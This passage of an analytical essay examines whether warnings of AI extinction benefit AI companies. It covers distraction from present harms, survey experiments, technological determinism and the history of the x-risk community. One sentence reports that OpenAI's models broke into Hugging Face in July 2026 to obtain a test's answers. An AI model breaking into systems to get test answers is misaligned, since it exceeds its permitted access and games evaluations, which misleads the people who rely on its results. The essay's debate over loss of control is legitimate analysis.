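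Danger is a reason to hurry, though, only for people who believe that somebody else will build the technology if the careful companies don't. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is greater than most executives do, and they conclude that nobody should build it. Companies would also have a reason to race even if no one had ever mentioned extinction, since the first to sell a better system wins customers. The fear probably helps most inside the companies. O'Sullivan says that safety teams give "moral cover" for rapid development, and an employee with doubts may well find it easier to stay if leaving would only help a more reckless rival.

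O'Sullivan's best example complicates his case. In November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. The board members resigned and Altman returned. O'Sullivan takes this as proof that the companies drop the rhetoric of superintelligence when it conflicts with money and control. But it is also a rare case of a leading AI builder almost losing his position, and by O'Sullivan's account he was saved by Microsoft's money and the loyalty of the staff. The idea of existential risk can have helped him only indirectly, by attracting that money and those employees in earlier years. It may also have put his position at risk. As O'Sullivan explains, OpenAI's unusual structure, with a nonprofit board in control of a business, makes sense if AGI is both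 a great promise and a threat to humanity, and without that structure this board would not have been there to dismiss him.

Fear of catastrophe can strengthen governments as well as companies. Grba discusses a paper in which Bostrom considers how to protect civilisation from technologies that could destroy it. One option is for everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor so that the police could step in early. A company might sell the government such a system, but the government would hold most of the new power.

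### Drawing attention from present harms

The most common charge is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The public, the press and legislators can attend to only so many problems, and extinction is more gripping than biased hiring software. While they talk about extinction, the pressure to deal with present harms weakens, and the companies carry on as before. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting the future as a choice between an AI apocalypse and an AI paradise draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives become extremely rich.

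O'Sullivan gives the fullest list of the harms he thinks people are ignoring. In Amazon's warehouses, handheld devices direct workers' movements and monitor their bathroom breaks. Hundreds of thousands of people, mainly in poorer countries, look at images of child abuse and violence all day so that AI systems can learn to filter them. Musk once recommended Bostrom's book on superintelligence and called AI potentially "more dangerous than nukes", but by O'Sullivan's figures, Musk's own AI company puts 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and other pollutants into the air of a working-class, largely Black community in Memphis.

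Gebru is more concerned with liability. She says that the executives lobby for self-regulation to avoid being held "liable through existing laws". The law already covers defective products, fraud and discrimination. If officials come to see AI as a new form of intelligence for which no law exists, they may wait for new rules and leave the old ones unused, even if everyone still cares about present harms.

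Critics disagree about whether the companies want more regulation or less. O'Sullivan says that the role of guardian conveniently requires "minimal regulation". Bristow and colleagues list burdensome rules among the benefits to the companies, because such rules hold back small competitors. A theory that counts both outcomes as a success for the companies could never be proved wrong. Bristow and colleagues also list distraction as a benefit, which suggests a way to test the theory. If fear is meant to distract, companies should welcome rules for powerful systems that do not exist yet and resist rules for the products they already sell.

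Some companies benefit from the opposite argument. Swoboda and colleagues report that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta was developing large models, so it had an interest in keeping legislators from regulating future ones. Gebru and Clegg have very different interests, but both say that talk of extinction is a distraction, and whether they are right depends on what people do after hearing it.

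### What survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part more than once. The February experiment had 3,000 participants in the United States, the May experiment had 1,500 there and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the June experiment had 4,800 in the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

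The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI as an existential threat, its immediate risks, or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the topic would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

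The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

| What participants rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
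|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

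The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It is adjusted here because the researchers tested many hypotheses. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Only one of the seven results is significant, and it goes against the distraction argument, since people who read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of causing immediate harm.

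One result does favour the critics. In the second study, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points, the largest change in the table, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study did not replicate this result. It had no British participants and asked everyone to rate all the statements in each category, whereas the earlier studies had asked for only one, but the fall in the second study may still have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more cautious than their title.

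Others have stated the result less carefully. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Mowshowitz wrote that Hoes had checked the claim that existential risk distracts from immediate harms, and that the claim "simply is not true". Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which leaves open the possibility that it does under other conditions.

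The experiments measured what people said shortly after reading five headlines, and years of news may have a different effect. More importantly, participants did not have to choose between risks. They could rate both extinction and biased software nine out of ten. Parliamentary committees have limited hearings, foundations have limited budgets and newspapers have one front page, so the people who run them have to put some issues ahead of others. The critics are mostly worried about those choices. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but regards the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulation as open.

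Concern also troubles a company only when people act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to picture themselves in the story. Harms closer to home, such as job loss or damage to mental health, raise more concern, according to the researchers, who tested messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, talk of extinction could suit the companies even though it distracts nobody, because it would fill the news with a worry that few people act on. But the paper dates from November 2025, and by the following October Ball was describing "political scrambling" over the existential threat, so at least some politicians had begun to react.

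### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

There is less evidence about institutions, and it is easier to interpret in two ways. Swoboda and colleagues broke the distraction argument into premises and checked each one. They asked whether talk of existential risk had increased investment, let executives dominate policy, shifted companies' public statements towards the future, and led politicians to legislate for future systems. They then asked whether any of this would reduce attention to present harms. They concluded that the argument was "largely unsupported", though they accepted that some distraction is possible. One of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, so this verdict also comes partly from an interested party.

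Their best example is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. If fear of future risks had drawn attention away from current problems, one would expect him to have done the reverse. But this is one governor, and his veto shows only that fear of catastrophe did not decide the outcome in that case.

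Swoboda's team and O'Sullivan draw opposite lessons from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Swoboda's team notes that it covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. O'Sullivan agrees that it mentioned such things, but says that it put its most forceful obligations on large, highly capable models and on future systems above a certain amount of computing power. Both descriptions can be true, and counting the topics in a law will not settle the matter, because a law can address a topic without attaching a penalty to it.

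The British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues defend that emphasis, arguing that international meetings naturally take up global dangers. But the House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords evidently accepted much of the critics' argument, though they added that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

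Müller and Spielkamp report that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research on alignment. This large sum is evidence of distraction only if some of it would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination or surveillance. A foundation that cares mainly about extinction might instead have spent it on preventing pandemics. Swoboda and colleagues point out that organisations working on present harms have continued to receive grants, and that Google searches for AI ethics have held steady or grown. This is also weak evidence against distraction, because ChatGPT made people curious about everything to do with AI, and interest in present harms might have grown faster if nobody had talked about extinction.

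As evidence about newsrooms, Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines that found alarming coverage of AI often had existential themes. That describes the content of the alarming stories, but to show that they distract from other issues, a researcher would need to follow the same newspapers over time and see whether stories about surveillance or working conditions became rarer when stories about extinction became more common. Coxon's resignation would be a good occasion for such a study because it changed the news suddenly and had nothing to do with warehouse work or facial recognition.

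### Whether people have to choose between present and future harms

Many people reply that the choice is false. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, responded in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) after *Nature* told its readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Bristow and colleagues, who describe the two camps as stereotypes, find that people in both want stronger regulation, distrust the companies' promises and support many of the same policies.

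The two kinds of harm may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does today could make other existential risks worse. Müller and Spielkamp, who side with the critics, describe a path in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and countries that can't cooperate can't deal with threats to their existence. On this view, someone who fears only extinction still has a reason to care about surveillance. Some rules would help with both kinds of harm. For example, if developers had to let independent experts test a model before release, the tests could reveal racial bias as well as hacking ability.

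Müller and Spielkamp nevertheless think that the two concerns often fail to coexist, because people who worry about the far future commonly judge an outcome by multiplying its value by its probability. If the future could hold a trillion people, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth a million lives on average, more than almost anything a government could do for people alive today. Anyone who reasons like this will always put extinction first, however serious the present harm. Müller and Spielkamp object that the probabilities are personal judgements presented as data, and that basic rights should not be traded away, however large the expected benefit.

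This is a good objection to arguments that combine a tiny probability with an enormous future. It has less force against people who think the danger is large and near. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent implies an expected toll of over 800 million people now living, without counting future generations. Many critics say his number has no sound basis, but that is a dispute about how likely the catastrophe is, and the disagreement about priorities mostly follows from it. Bristow and colleagues likewise trace many of the quarrels between the two camps to different views of how likely AI is to escape human control.

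Even people who accept both dangers may have to choose which to work on first. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and abusive material from a model's training data, which might make the model fairer but do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A safety team with one free month would have to decide which matters more. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* addresses who gets to make such decisions, arguing that wealthy groups in the global North have treated extinction as the most important risk, while countries such as Kenya were already suffering from organised misinformation before chatbots existed. A Kenyan voter might agree that both dangers are real but still object that people in San Francisco and London had decided which matters more.

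## The charge that warnings treat technology as beyond human choice

Some critics object more to the view of technology behind the warnings than to what AI builders gain from them. They say that people who warn of existential risk describe AI as a force that follows its own course, which everyone else can only prepare for. Norman Lewis made this charge in *The problem with AI apocalypticism*, published in the online magazine Spiked in the week of the 2023 extinction statement. He called the warnings "an extreme form of technological determinism" in which "machines are agents, while humans are passive objects". If he is right, the warnings could protect AI builders even without advertising or distracting from anything, because people don't try to take a decision away from a company if they think there is no decision to make.

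### Technological determinism and its rivals

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. In *Does Technology Drive History?*, an essay collection he edited with fellow historian Leo Marx, Smith (1994) traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam mill gives you the industrial capitalist. According to the course notes *Technological Determinism (MSTU 4020; Week 2)*, Smith and Leo Marx distinguish a hard version, in which the power to change society lies in the technology itself, from a soft version, in which technology matters as one part of a social, economic, political and cultural setting.

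The stirrup is a standard example. The historian Lynn White argued that it created feudal society, because it let a rider strike hard without falling off, and armoured cavalry were so expensive that society had to reorganise to support them. MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, point out that the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England. Among the Franks it combined with other conditions, such as a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth. This counts against hard determinism but is compatible with the soft version.

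MacKenzie and Wajcman also separate two questions that determinists tend to merge. The first is how a technology affects society once people have it, and they think determinism is partly right about this. The second is why technologies change. Determinists answer that technology follows science or its own momentum. MacKenzie and Wajcman reject this answer more firmly, saying it "promotes a passive attitude to technological change" because people who believe it think about how to adapt and not about what to build.

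Their evidence includes the German chemical firm I. G. Farben, which learned to make ammonia by combining chemicals with hydrogen under high pressure, then used similar methods to make wood alcohol and later petrol from coal. The American company Du Pont also moved from ammonia to wood alcohol, but did not see petrol as the natural next step. Germany wanted fuel that an enemy could not cut off in wartime, and the United States had no such need.

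Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, developed the best-known alternative to determinism. They argue that a new device has "interpretative flexibility", meaning that different social groups understand it differently, until a process of "closure" settles what it is. They illustrate this with the bicycle. The groups concerned with the high-wheeled model of the 1870s included its makers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling altogether, according to *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*. A tall front wheel could seem thrilling to an athlete and merely dangerous to someone else, so the machine alone did not determine which design would win.

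The political theorist Langdon Winner takes a position between these two. As MacKenzie and Wajcman summarise him, he holds that people can build politics into a design, as Robert Moses did with New York roads that made travel easier for some groups and harder for others. Winner also argues that some technologies suit certain political arrangements whoever owns them. He expected a plutonium economy to need heavy surveillance to prevent theft, a prediction that had not come true by 1999. If a technology can have such effects regardless of its owner's intentions, the decision whether to adopt it matters more.

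### Machines as agents and people out of sight

Critics of AI warnings often begin by objecting to sentences that make technology the subject, as if it acted by itself. Leo Marx objected to historians writing that the cotton-picking machine transformed the economy of the American South and sent Black farm workers to northern cities. In a passage quoted by The New Atlantis, he says that treating machines as causes diverts attention from the human relations responsible for such changes. The Frailest Thing's *Leo Marx and Jacques Ellul on Technological Determinism* (2011) also quotes him as saying that belief in technology as a driving force relieves citizens of hard decisions and deepens their "sense of political impotence".

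Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, found the same habit in writing about AI. They analysed 31 English-language texts, including blog posts, interviews and manifestos, mostly by prominent technology commentators in the year after ChatGPT's release. They classed 13 as enthusiastic about AI, 10 as catastrophist, 5 as critical of both positions and 3 as presenting several views. They identified recurring themes in the texts, compared the claims with technical research and considered their political effects.

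Garibay-Petersen and colleagues found that in the catastrophist texts, AI often seems to develop itself and to be about to escape. People reappear only to regulate or control it. Altman, for example, told Congress in 2023 that "government and industry together can manage the risks". The researchers object that this gives people the task of responding to AI without making anyone responsible for creating it. They quote the political theorist Lucia Rafanelli, who says that a woman rejected for a job by a sexist AI system is subject to the power of those who wrote its code and those who chose to use it.

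This objection is fair in the case of Altman, whose company was creating the risks he offered to manage. It also fits the 2023 extinction statement, which refers to the risk "from AI" and names no company. It fits less well with the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause, which they also quote. That letter describes AI laboratories in "an out-of-control race" to develop systems that nobody can reliably control. Even if the systems are uncontrollable, the laboratories are the ones racing, and the letter asked them to stop.

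Garibay-Petersen and colleagues also say that talk of AI agency overstates what the systems can do. Their evidence, such as GPT-4's trouble with programming problems published after its training, comes largely from models of 2023 and 2024 and is now out of date. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to get the answers to a test, and it is hard to describe this without saying that they did something. But recognising that a machine can act does not excuse the people behind it, just as saying that a dog bit a child does not excuse the owner who left the gate open.

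The researchers picked the 31 texts by hand, so the texts can show how some influential people wrote about AI, but not how common such language is among everyone who warns of existential risk. The researchers also acknowledge that short pieces for general readers leave out nuance. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) chose their texts more systematically. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic literature, for work on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. They found 233 publications and, after removing duplicates, checking abstracts and reading more closely, kept 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper, using a shared list of questions.

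They report that almost none of the papers discusses what AI development depends on, such as investment, chips, training data, server farms and international politics. The papers present AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities simply increase. Among the few exceptions, a paper by Thorstad points out that engineers cannot keep shrinking transistors forever, and one by Leggett compares an uncontrollable AI to a corporate market that already manipulates people for profit.

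The omission matters because each of those conditions depends on somebody's decision. A company orders the chips, an investor pays for them, and a local authority lets the company build the server farm. A reader who never hears about these decisions may well conclude that AI grows on its own. But leaving out human choices is different from denying them. An engineer can ask whether a proposed dam would hold without discussing who will pay for it, and a philosopher can similarly ask whether anyone could control a superintelligence. One author in the review, Turchin, even ties the chance of a breakthrough to the number of people working on AI, which depends on decisions about money and careers.

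The way Bareis and colleagues selected papers may also have produced some of the pattern. They kept only papers whose main subject was existential risk, so a study of chip supply or corporate power that mentioned extinction briefly would not have qualified. They also left out the blogs, books and institute websites where, as they note, much of the debate takes place. Their results refer to "many" papers or "almost no" papers without giving counts, which makes it hard to tell how strong the pattern is.

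### One future or several

Critics also complain that the warnings present a single future. In a complaint close to Sloane's, Garibay-Petersen and colleagues say that enthusiasts and catastrophists both treat time as a line leading to a known destination and disagree only about whether it is salvation or damnation. Both groups then demand urgent action. In an emergency, a few people usually decide for everyone, and when the industry raises the alarm, its own companies look like the obvious choice to make those decisions. The researchers admit that critics of the industry can sound urgent too. Gebru and her colleagues responded to the call for a pause by writing that "it is indeed time to act", but they meant acting against exploitation by AI companies.

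Scholars often call such pictures of the future sociotechnical imaginaries. The term comes from Sheila Jasanoff, who defines them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can achieve. Others also use the term for feared futures. An imaginary is more than a prediction because institutions act on it. For example, a government that pictures cheap nuclear power in every home may pay for reactors and neglect the alternatives.

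Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared how three camps imagine the future of AI, using one manifesto-style text for each. MIRI's *The Problem* represented people who warn of existential risk. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen represented accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The research philosophy of Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represented critical scholars, who concentrate on present harms. For each text, they examined what future it describes, who is expected to win or lose, what role science plays, and how much people can do to change the outcome.

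On the last question, Oldenburg and Papyshev call MIRI's account "explicitly fatalistic", though they accept that it leaves governments a narrow window to act together. Andreessen gives agency to entrepreneurs and markets, and treats regulators as obstacles to the only path to prosperity. DAIR gives it to communities that organise, including by refusing to build harmful systems, but expects AI to deepen inequality if they do not. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps are deterministic, because each regards the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy.

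The word "unless" makes this conclusion much weaker than it sounds. A doctor who says an infection will kill a patient unless she takes antibiotics is not a fatalist. By Oldenburg and Papyshev's standard, almost any serious warning would count as deterministic. DAIR fails the test although it explicitly recommends refusing technology, which suggests that the test is too strict. Oldenburg and Papyshev also set out to study how the groups "construct AI's future as inevitable", which assumes part of what they went on to find.

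The study is also narrow, with only one text for each camp, and its authors call it a snapshot. MIRI is among the most pessimistic organisations that warn of existential risk, so its views can't represent those of Altman or Hinton. Andreessen is a single investor with an unusually combative style. The comparison is useful for understanding each text's argument, but it can't establish how much agency the average member of either camp thinks people have.

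Oldenburg and Papyshev's complaint about narrow choices is more convincing. MIRI offers little between extinction and a worldwide "off switch" for superintelligence research. They would prefer governments to try policies on a small scale, measure the results and correct mistakes, as South Korea did when it kept adjusting its response to Covid-19. They recognise the obvious objection that people can correct a mistake only if they survive it. Regulators learned from the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, but MIRI thinks nobody would get a second try with a superintelligence. Oldenburg and Papyshev reply that most AI failures so far have been visible and gradual, and they leave open how far the nuclear comparison holds. The remaining dispute is about how a superintelligence would behave rather than whether people have choices.

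### What a call to stop presupposes

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote Yudkowsky's 2023 sentence "If we go ahead on this everyone will die" to illustrate the demand for urgent action. They then say that catastrophists and enthusiasts share a deterministic view in which only one future is possible. But Yudkowsky's sentence is conditional, as is the title of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In both, the deaths depend on people building the machine, and asking people not to build it makes sense only if they can refrain.

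Lewis's argument has the same problem. He accuses the people who warn about AI of believing that humans are powerless, but also of "shackling us to a culture of low expectations" by trying to constrain AI with laws. If laws can constrain AI, humans are not powerless before it. His disagreement with them seems to be about how people should use their power, since he wants people to develop the technology and they want to restrain it.

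Yudkowsky and Soares are close to hard determinists about what superintelligence would do to society. They think that if someone builds it with anything like present methods, everyone dies, whatever the builder's politics or intentions. This goes further than Winner's claim about plutonium, because it leaves no room for laws and customs to soften the effect. But they are not determinists about why the technology develops, since they blame companies and researchers who could do otherwise. MacKenzie and Wajcman argue that determinism about how technology develops is the kind that makes people passive.

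The critics can still object that "anyone" refers to a person but to no one in particular, although only a few companies can afford to train the largest models. A warning about "anyone" spreads responsibility from those companies to humanity in general. Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason to use the word, since they think the outcome would be the same whoever built the machine. But that reason concerns the danger, and a voter who wants to know whom to hold responsible still needs the companies' names.

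### Four claims about inevitability

Much of the confusion comes from running together four claims:

1. Someone will build AGI.
2. Someone will build it soon.
3. If anyone builds it, it will escape human control.
4. Nobody can stop people from building it.

The second claim implies the first. The third leaves open whether AGI will ever exist. Only the fourth rules out a choice about building it, and it could be false even if the other three were true, since people may fail to stop something that they could have stopped. Similarly, I may correctly predict that my neighbour will drive to work tomorrow, although he could take the bus.

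The leading speakers combine these claims differently. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues report that by early 2024 Altman had predicted AGI in four to five years and Amodei in two to three. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026). That figure could include disasters other than a loss of control.

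| Speaker or argument | Someone will build AGI | Soon | It will escape control | Nobody can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Likely without intervention | Possibly, but the date is uncertain | Yes, with present methods | No |
| Altman | Yes | Yes | No, if government and industry manage the risks | No, since he has discussed a need to slow down |
| Amodei | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No, since he signed a request for tools to slow AI |
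| Andreessen | Hopes so | Wants it as fast as possible | No | No, and he fears that regulators will |
| "If we don't build it, a rival will" | Yes | Usually | Not if the right people build it first | Yes |

Andreessen's row may seem surprising, because Oldenburg and Papyshev describe him as a believer in inevitable progress. But he argues that governments should let companies build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", which would be unnecessary if governments could not slow them down. He also rejects claims of AI risk, yet Bareis and colleagues list his ties to Vice President JD Vance among the connections that moved the existential-risk agenda into US policymaking. They confuse a man who wants AI as soon as possible with people who want to prevent it, probably because both expect AI to be extremely powerful.

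Some speakers do fit the critics' description. Bareis and colleagues quote the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. As quoted, his conclusion is unconditional. Oldenburg and Papyshev similarly say that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark regard AGI as an unavoidable milestone, but their source for Tegmark is a 2018 book. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which he heads, asked companies to pause, so either he had changed his mind or "unavoidable" overstated his view.

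The fourth claim fits best in arguments for racing. A company can justify building a dangerous technology before a less careful rival does only if nobody can stop the rival. If governments could stop both, the company would have no reason to hurry. Companies often defend a weaker claim, that none of them can safely stop alone. This is plausible because, as MacKenzie and Wajcman say, market competition and the threat of war force organisations to adopt new technology or fall behind. But the weaker claim is a reason for an agreement that binds every competitor, and it supports racing only when combined with the claim that such an agreement is impossible.

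Governments make the same argument. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite earlier research that found that the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They also quote a 2025 US executive order saying that the country must "act decisively to retain global leadership". An official who has never worried about extinction can still believe that nobody can stop AI, so the belief does not depend on the warnings.

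The four claims also show a gap in the argument that fear gives AI builders power. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin, whom Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote, says that if "AI evangelists" persuade people that AGI is "possible, imminent, and dangerous", people may feel compelled to entrust their fate to the evangelists. But people who believed all three things might shut down the evangelists' companies instead. To prefer trusting the companies, they would also have to believe that nobody can prevent AGI and that these companies are the best at making it safe. Some executives encourage both beliefs, while Yudkowsky and Soares reject them.

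### Whether a forecast can help to bring about what it forecasts

A claim that nobody can stop AI may come true because people believe it. If every government expects the others to continue, none will work toward an agreement, and the lack of one will seem to confirm that it was impossible. *Professor Warns That the Wealthy Are Trying to Use AI to Seize* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that the sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom warned a Detroit audience about this in 2025 and proposed refusal. She said that people who sell the future as settled do so because "it is deeply unsettled", and that if the public accepts that it is settled, "then we will create that for them".

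Money can have the same effect. Investors who expect AGI to arrive soon pay for the chips and researchers that make it more likely. Once they have invested, everyone involved has a reason to continue. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, whose research on national AI strategies Oldenburg and Papyshev cite, argue that shared visions of AI create this "lock-in" effect, because investments have to produce returns and promises have to be kept. MacKenzie and Wajcman describe a similar process for technology in general, in which people improve whatever they have already adopted, so an early lead that began by chance can become a real advantage.

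But belief has limits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a microchip doubles at regular intervals, probably held for so long partly because chip makers expected rivals to keep up with it and planned accordingly. Their expectations could not make transistors shrink forever, and Thorstad notes that growth in the number of components has been slowing. Likewise, confidence will not produce AGI if it turns out to be scientifically impossible.

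A warning differs from a confident forecast because the people who give it hope to prove themselves wrong, but it can still backfire. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs. The letter noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines and urged the government to support research. It helped start the effort that became the Manhattan Project. Germany never mounted a sustained attempt to build a bomb, and Einstein deeply regretted signing. Technology and Society calls the letter "the mother of all warnings" about an emerging technology and takes it as an example of how a warning can start a race to build what people fear.

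The comparison with AI holds only in part. Einstein's letter asked for faster research, so the race followed from its advice as well as from fear. An atomic bomb also threatened mainly the other side, so having one first was an advantage. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else, so building it first would give them no advantage.

Their warning could still encourage a race among people who believe only part of it. A minister might accept that superintelligence would be enormously powerful but doubt that it would escape control, and so hear the warning as a description of a decisive weapon. Existential-risk researchers cannot prevent this just by repeating how dangerous the technology is, because the minister already accepts that it is powerful. They would have to convince ministers that nobody could control it, or that all the competitors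 could agree to stop.

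## The reply of existential-risk researchers

Critics accuse people who warn of existential risk of serving the AI companies' interests, and several of those accused have answered in detail. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) considers three versions of the charge: that the warnings advertise the product, that they distract from nearer harms, and that they persuade governments to trust only a few large firms. He calls all three "clearly false" and says that such a corporate plot would be "incredibly dumb". He argues that AI experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

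His first two points are about where the fear comes from. They are good evidence that the fear is sincere, which many critics already grant, but weaker evidence about who benefits, since a firm can profit from an idea it did not invent.

### An idea older than the companies

The fear of superintelligence is decades older than the companies now trying to build it. I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, fifty years before OpenAI was founded. He wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

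Yudkowsky was at first enthusiastic about superintelligence. The literary scholar Lee Konstantinou recounts in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that in 1998 the young Yudkowsky declared he would side with the machines if it came down to "Us or Them". In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to help bring about superintelligence. He later decided that a superintelligence would kill everyone by default, and the institute, now called MIRI, campaigns against building one. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the argument to general readers in 2014. Coxon came across the book at school, about a decade before he resigned from Anthropic, according to ChinaTechNews' *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026).

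Soares cites this history when people tell him that the companies' talk of superintelligence is public relations. In the interview *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), he answers that "we've been around longer than them". He says MIRI's staff spoke to some of the founders before the companies existed, often to give advice that the founders ignored.

Alexander makes a similar case for Amodei, who discussed with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before he worked in technology, how superintelligence might destroy humanity. That he voiced this fear years before he had anything to sell is evidence against its being a sales pitch. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, Amodei worried about an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley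 recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to the question "How do we win?" But Amodei later founded one of the leading competitors in the race he had feared.

Yudkowsky's circle also helped the companies get started. Konstantinou writes that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first took superintelligence seriously after hearing a talk by Yudkowsky. In 2010 Legg and Hassabis spoke at a conference that Yudkowsky organised. Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, who also helped fund the Singularity Institute, at a party in Thiel's townhouse. Thiel put $2.25 million into DeepMind and became its first major investor. Google later bought the company for between $400 million and $650 million. Altman once joked that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI" than anyone else.

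Seymour, in Jacobin, says the threat of extinction was part of the justification for founding OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind. Some people who worry about AI have said much the same about their own side. One commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), wrote that "the AI Safety community has created the AGI race". *What just happened?*, another piece of self-criticism, says the community hardly criticised AGI companies until recently.

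This history refutes the claim that the companies made up the danger to sell chatbots. It does not rule out any of the four ways in which fear might help them, and it supports one, since OpenAI and Anthropic both exist partly because their founders wanted somebody more careful to build AGI first. The case of DeepMind is less clear. Legg learned from Yudkowsky to take superintelligence seriously, but an investor can believe superintelligence is possible without fearing it.

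Alexander's evidence from outside the companies is a stronger reply to the argument about authority. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 per cent or higher, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. Governments can therefore consult academics about the risk instead of relying on AI companies. Alexander also notes that Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, so running an AI company does not necessarily lead someone to warn of extinction.

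The survey doesn't show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because Alexander gives no comparable figures for the companies. Hinton is also an imperfect example of an outsider, because he worked at Google until 2023. And a government that knows professors are worried still has to decide whom to trust with the solution. It may turn to the companies, which have the models, the computers and most of the engineers.

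### Demands for a halt

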